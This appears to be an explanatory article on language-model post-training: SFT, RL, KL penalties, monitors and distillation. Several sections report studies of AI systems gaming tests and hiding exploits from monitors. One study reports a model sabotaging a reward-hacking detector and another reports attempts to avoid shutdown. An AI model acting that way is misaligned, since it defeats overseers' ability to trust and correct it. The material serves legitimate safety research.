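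Cheating rates among the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences mean little, since the 95% range for another model that scored 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so modern training doesn't inevitably produce a high rate. Like the guessing rates described earlier, these figures don't isolate the effect of RL.

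### When narrow demonstrations cause broad misbehaviour

SFT can give a model faults that don't appear in its demonstrations, so a developer can't always predict them by reading the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, answered with programs that contained security flaws and no warning about them. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against human interests. Some said that AI should rule over people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

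The most informative comparison used the same flawed programs in demonstrations where the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This version caused almost no misalignment. Both versions raised the probability of the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that harming an unsuspecting user fits a generally malicious character, which is common in the model's pre-training text. Making that character more likely would change answers on subjects other than code too.

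Demonstrations of cheating can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used SFT to teach models to exploit flawed scoring rules on short, harmless tasks. The models then exploited scoring rules in new situations, and GPT-4.1 sometimes also tried to avoid being shut down. A model does not search for new exploits during SFT, but one that has learned to cheat from demonstrations may find them afterwards. Even demonstrations that contain nothing bad can make a model less safe. In an experiment described earlier, SFT on long, correct mathematical reasoning made a model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

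Models can even imitate cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. When they moved to a new problem with no submissions to see, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. The agents' parameters didn't change, so the cheating spread only through the text they had read.

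### Broad misbehaviour from reinforcement learning

RL can produce the same kind of generalisation from a reward that developers might really use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable. They first gave the model information about possible exploits, either in documents or in the prompt. One exploit was to end the program early with a success code, so that the tests appeared to pass.

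The model learned to use the exploits, and at about the same time it became misaligned in ways that had not been rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent. Because the model learned about the exploits beforehand, the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them on its own during RL.

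The same tendency can also help. OpenAI reported in 2026 that using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on several separate tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with open tools. On a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, 100 steps of GRPO improved the rewarded traits in new subject areas and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile instructions. The effects on other models were much weaker, possibly because those models had less room to improve.

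Broad misalignment can therefore come from either method, but bad examples enter the training data in different ways. With SFT, someone has to write a bad example or fail to filter it out, and a developer can inspect the whole dataset before training starts. With RL, the model can produce one at any point in the run, among millions of rollouts, and training then reinforces it because it earned a high reward. SFT is safer in this respect if the demonstrations contain no bad examples, which is hard to ensure when they come from another model that was trained with RL.

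### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The oldest remedy is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of exploiting the tests on each of two problems. On the first it also has a 20% chance of a correct solution, and on the second it has none. With a reward of 1 for passing, the best policies are:

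| | First problem: correct solution | First problem: exploit | Second problem: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Weak penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 95% | 5% | 99.6% |
| Strong penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 40% | 2% | 2.7% |

On the first problem, the exploit stays at a twentieth of the correct solution's probability, because both earn the same reward. Without the penalty, nothing in the RL objective would preserve this ratio. On the second, if the penalty is weak, the model ends up using only the exploit. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the model's success rate at 40% on a problem it could have learned to solve almost every time. The penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is, so it discourages a good solution as much as an equally unusual exploit. It also takes extra compute, since the reference model has to process every rollout.

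Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing against learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and ran RL against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. At a given distance from the starting point, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

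### Monitors, and why penalties can hide cheating

A more direct approach is to have a second model read the rollouts and flag any that cheat. But if the developer lowers the reward for flagged rollouts, training can teach the model to hide its cheating. Suppose a rollout earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if its written reasoning openly plans an exploit. In a group of eight rollouts, four fail, two announce an exploit and use it, one uses the exploit without mentioning it, and one solves the task. GRPO gives the failures an advantage of −0.90, the announced exploits +0.30, and the unmentioned exploit +1.51, the same as the real solution. Training therefore reinforces both kinds of exploit, and the unmentioned kind more strongly.

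In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that developers can monitor the reasoning for bad intentions but can't train directly against any they find.

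Discarding the flagged rollouts doesn't solve the problem either, because every monitor misses some kinds of cheating, and those still earn full reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that neither filtering nor penalties prevented reward hacking when the monitor made systematic errors. An alternative method in the paper keeps the flagged rollouts and their rewards but lets them update only a separate set of added parameters. After training, the developer deletes those parameters, which removes much or all of the cheating but keeps the improvement on the intended tasks. Being flagged doesn't lower the model's reward, so the model has no incentive to hide from the monitor. So far this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, plus a related experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from rollouts that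 contained cheating.

### Changing what the model learns from cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating from generalising without preventing the cheating itself. They used inoculation prompting, which means they told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them in more than 99% of rollouts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Permission also changed what a model learned from the same text in the insecure code experiment, when the user had asked for insecure code. One drawback of inoculation prompting is that the model gets a lot of practice at cheating. Højmark and colleagues add that the method can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

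Later SFT or RLVR can also wear away earlier safety training. To avoid this, StevenWagter and Dumas (2026), in *Alignment training via grafting avoids post-training erosion*, do the safety training separately from the rest of post-training, then add the resulting parameter change to the finished model. In one small experiment, this reduced the cheating that a model had learned through RLVR from 58 of 60 attempts to 7.

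The easiest remedy is to tell the finished model not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 computer security tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes came from cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. A strict prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction against cheating made it more common. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

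## How are the two methods combined today?

Most developers use both methods. SFT usually comes first because RL needs a model that already uses the right answer format and sometimes succeeds at the task. According to Thinking Machines, SFT can also teach a model to produce tokens it would never have chosen, whereas RL selects among outputs the model already produces. Since 2025, many developers have added a third step, in which the model being trained writes answers and a teacher model scores every token.

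### When to stop SFT

The SFT checkpoint with the best test score may not be the best starting point for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving during SFT for up to four passes through the same demonstrations, but its score after RL stopped rising beyond two passes. SFT greatly raised a Qwen3 model's score, but the more SFT the model had, the worse it did after RL.

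One reason may be that long SFT makes a model's answers too similar to each other. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this on two programming models, changing only the length of SFT:

| Model | Passes through the SFT data | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
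| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

On the Qwen model, longer SFT halved the entropy and harmed the RL that followed. With eight rollouts per problem, a group gives no signal when all eight fail. This happens in more than half of the groups once the success rate drops below 8.3%, because $0.917^8 \approx 0.5$. The Qwen model with the longest SFT fell below that rate early in RL. The DeepSeek model stayed far above that rate, and longer SFT did not harm its RL.

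The Qwen result is less dramatic than it looks in the table. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the two Qwen checkpoints scored 59.7% and 55.3% after RL, and RL had lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints they tried. Something else was probably wrong with that RL run.

Other studies found similar reversals. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model was a better starting point for RL after 8 passes of SFT than after 16, although its pass@1 was higher after 16. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the SFT variant that gave one Qwen model the best score before RL gave it the worst score afterward. But in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model's results after RL rose steeply with more SFT, peaked, and then held up well as SFT continued, so too little SFT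 can evidently hurt results as much as too much.

To better predict a model's performance after RL, Kang and colleagues recommend measuring its loss on demonstrations it has not seen and its pass@k at a large $k$. These measures ruled out many poor checkpoints in their experiments, but *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT* found that pass@k did not always rank the candidates correctly. A short RL trial is not a reliable test, because the model that improves fastest at first may not end with the highest score.

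### On-policy distillation step by step

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns by SFT on a teacher's answers. On-policy distillation has the student write the answers instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given each token. This takes a single pass through the network, since the teacher writes nothing.
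3. Each token receives its own advantage, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a given point, the advantage equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so the procedure minimises

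$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first. SFT on the teacher's answers minimises the divergence with the teacher's distribution first.

Suppose the student answers the sticker problem with "5 + 2 = 7. 7 × 3 = 21". After "5 + 2", the student gives "=" a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gives it only 0.05 because it puts most of its probability on "×". That token's advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.6) \approx -2.5$. The final "21" gets an advantage close to zero, because both models give it a high probability after "7 × 3 =". GRPO would have penalised every token equally. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice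 cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalised the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer.

Each token gets its score immediately, so the student does not need to finish its answer, and no verifier is necessary. The student can raise its score only by behaving more like the teacher. This rules out the usual kind of reward hacking, although the student can presumably still learn to cheat from a teacher that does.

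### How much it saves

The best-known figures come from the developers of Qwen3, and Thinking Machines reprints them. An 8-billion-parameter model first learned from a larger model's answers and then continued in one of two ways:

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

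Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The company estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation used one-ninth of the compute if the demonstrations already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Nobody ran the larger SFT, and the estimate depends on progress continuing at the same rate.

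A second experiment compares distillation with RL more directly. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. The company's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and a student can skip the search once the teacher has found one. The comparison covers only the compute needed to copy the ability. It leaves out the RL run that produced the teacher, so it is little help in estimating how much compute a model needs to acquire the ability in the first place.

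On-policy distillation can also repair damage from SFT. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

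Pan and colleagues point out that the method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out most closed models, and that the teacher and student must share a vocabulary. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two must also reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher test score.

### Merging several specialists

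A company may want one model that writes software, searches the web and declines to guess, but training it on all of these at once is difficult. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA explains that as the number of RL environments grows, each subject contributes only a few examples to a batch, which dilutes its training signal. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation avoids this by first training a separate specialist model for each subject, mostly with RL. A single student model then answers prompts from all the subjects, and the specialist in each prompt's subject scores the answer.

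Lambert traces the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and says OpenAI's latest GPT models use it too. The recipes vary:

- Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then specialists, then distillation. By default it adds an ordinary RL advantage, based on the outcome, to the teacher's score for each token.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek's previous model. Each specialist still went through SFT and GRPO.
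- NVIDIA kept a general RL stage, trained more than ten specialists, distilled them, and then trained some new specialists from the improved student for a second round.
- The developers of Solar Open 2 merged twelve specialists with the KL divergence as the only objective, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Students usually came close to their teachers, with some clear exceptions:

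| Model | Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
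| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The largest shortfalls involved both web-research teachers, which got their advantage from SFT, and NVIDIA's teacher for expert questions, which had learned from a large set of solutions the student never saw, written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A teacher can only score what the student writes, so if the student rarely attempts the teacher's kind of reasoning, the scores contain little information about it. On-policy distillation shares this weakness with RL, even though its signal is much denser.

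To address this, NVIDIA gave the student a little SFT on the teacher's data before distillation. The student then scored 44.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 33.0 without this step, and 46.7 rather than 35.3 on a test of office work. The step made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the gain may have come directly from the extra SFT rather than from better distillation, as the comparison doesn't separate the two.

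### Is distillation better than one large RL run?

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, a paper partly from Xiaomi, compared ways of combining three subjects in one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The subjects were mathematics, instruction-following and software. All methods started from the same SFT checkpoint, and the score is the share of the gap between that checkpoint and the specialists that each method closed:

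| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 93.7% |
| RL on all three subjects at once | 88.2% |
| Adding together the specialists' parameter changes | 85.7% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82.4% |
| RL on one subject after another | 77.5% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 32.8% |

Distillation beats mixed RL by only about 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software. In following instructions and software, it reached its plateau after 25,000 to 30,000 answers each, whereas mixed RL took 150,000 or more. But training the specialists had already used about that many per subject, so the whole procedure needed no fewer answers overall. Its main attraction may be organisational, because separate teams can work on the specialists in parallel and a failed run affects only one specialist.

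The choice of teacher mattered more than the method. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student became slightly worse at mathematics than it was before distillation. With a version of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, its score fell below 1%. The specialist had come from the student's SFT checkpoint, and its distribution was several times closer to the student's than the larger model's was. Thinking Machines succeeded with a teacher that did not descend from its student, but it had first run SFT on a similar model's answers.

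Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. The advantage described above depends only on the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found this estimate noisy and often unstable, so it computes the divergence over the entire vocabulary. NVIDIA tried that but saw no improvement, and its results on some agent tests were consistently worse. The company suggests that a teacher's full distribution is unreliable when the student has written something the teacher never would. More distillation can also lower scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes a later NVIDIA model, reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

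### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither a verifier nor a second model. It relies on the fact that a language model usually answers better with a worked solution in front of it. Joshi and colleagues describe the procedure. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer $\hat y$. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees the demonstration $y^*$, and the student learns to match the copy's distribution at each token of its own answer:

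$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a moving average of the student's. After each student update, they move a small fraction of the way towards the student's new values, so the teacher improves gradually.

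In the sticker problem, a student that has written "5 + 2" might put most of its probability on "=". The copy, which has the demonstration's "2 × 3 = 6" in its context, puts more on "×", which is also a correct way to continue. Ordinary SFT would instead train the student on the demonstrator's wording from the first word, "The". Correcting the student's own text should cause less forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found the method less sensitive to training settings than SFT, though well-tuned SFT came close on most tasks.

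The weakness is that a model shown the solution also writes differently. Pan and colleagues, who studied a closely related method, found that the copy tends toward shorter, more confident answers and reconsiders less often. Student models that imitated it stopped reasoning at length, and some training runs became unstable. Their alternative subtracts the effect of a wrong solution from that of a right one, as described earlier, and uses the result only to adjust the size of GRPO's update at each token. The verifier's result still determines whether a token becomes more or less likely.

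### Making the SFT loss more like RL

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and change how much each one counts. In 2025, Qin and Springenberg showed that SFT on filtered answers already maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Suppose a model $\mu$ wrote the answers and each has a reward $r$ of 0 or 1. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \ln u$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r\left(1 + \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right]$$

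Only $\ln \pi_\theta(y)$ on the right depends on the parameters, and maximising its average over the correct answers is SFT. The bound is exact when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the new model makes a correct answer three times as likely as $\mu$ did, that answer should count for three times its reward, but in the bound it counts for only $1 + \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ times. Their variant tightens the bound by giving more weight to answers that are more likely under a recent version of the model than under $\mu$.

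Dynamic fine-tuning, the method of Wu and colleagues described earlier, weights each token by its current probability. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that this nearly ignores improbable tokens, which are often the ones that contain something new. Ideally, they argue, the weight should depend on how much more likely the expert is than the model to use a token. The expert's probabilities are unknown, so they substitute a constant $\bar p = 0.93$, roughly the average probability that models give to tokens in their own correct answers. For a token with probability $q$, the weight is

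$$w(q) = q\,\max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

InfoSFT thus concentrates on tokens the model is uncertain about. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that it outperformed SFT and dynamic fine-tuning in mathematics and programming. However, they used the same learning rate for all three methods in each comparison, and SFT might have done better with a rate tuned for it.

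Reweighting cannot credit the other correct answers, so Xie and colleagues change the target itself. Their method, Target-SFT, trusts the demonstrated token only as far as the model already believes in it, and divides the remaining probability among alternatives that the model and a teacher both find plausible. In the three-answer example, the demonstration is A, and the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose a teacher gives them 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the remainder follows the teacher alone. The target is then

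$$0.2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 \times (0.45,\, 0.10,\, 0.45) = (0.56,\, 0.08,\, 0.36)$$

and the gradient on the logits is $(0.36, -0.42, 0.06)$. Unlike SFT and dynamic fine-tuning, this raises C, which is also correct. Target-SFT did best in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tried, but it needs a teacher as well as demonstrations, which makes it partly a form of distillation.

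### The methods side by side

In this table, a method uses negative examples if it can lower the probability of text it trains on:

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal | Negative examples | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrator | Every token | No | Demonstrations |
| Dynamic fine-tuning, InfoSFT | Demonstrator | Every token, with different weights | No | Demonstrations |
| Target-SFT | Demonstrator | Every token, including alternatives | No | Demonstrations and a teacher |
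| Rejection sampling | The model | Pass or fail for each answer | No | Verifier or reward model |
| GRPO, PPO | The model | Usually one score for each answer | Yes | Verifier or reward model |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Usually other models or people | One comparison for each pair | Yes | Ranked pairs of answers |
| On-policy distillation | The model | Every token | Yes, token by token | A compatible teacher |
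| Multi-teacher distillation | The model | Every token | Yes, token by token | Specialist teachers, mostly trained with RL |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | The model | Every token | Yes, token by token | Demonstrations |
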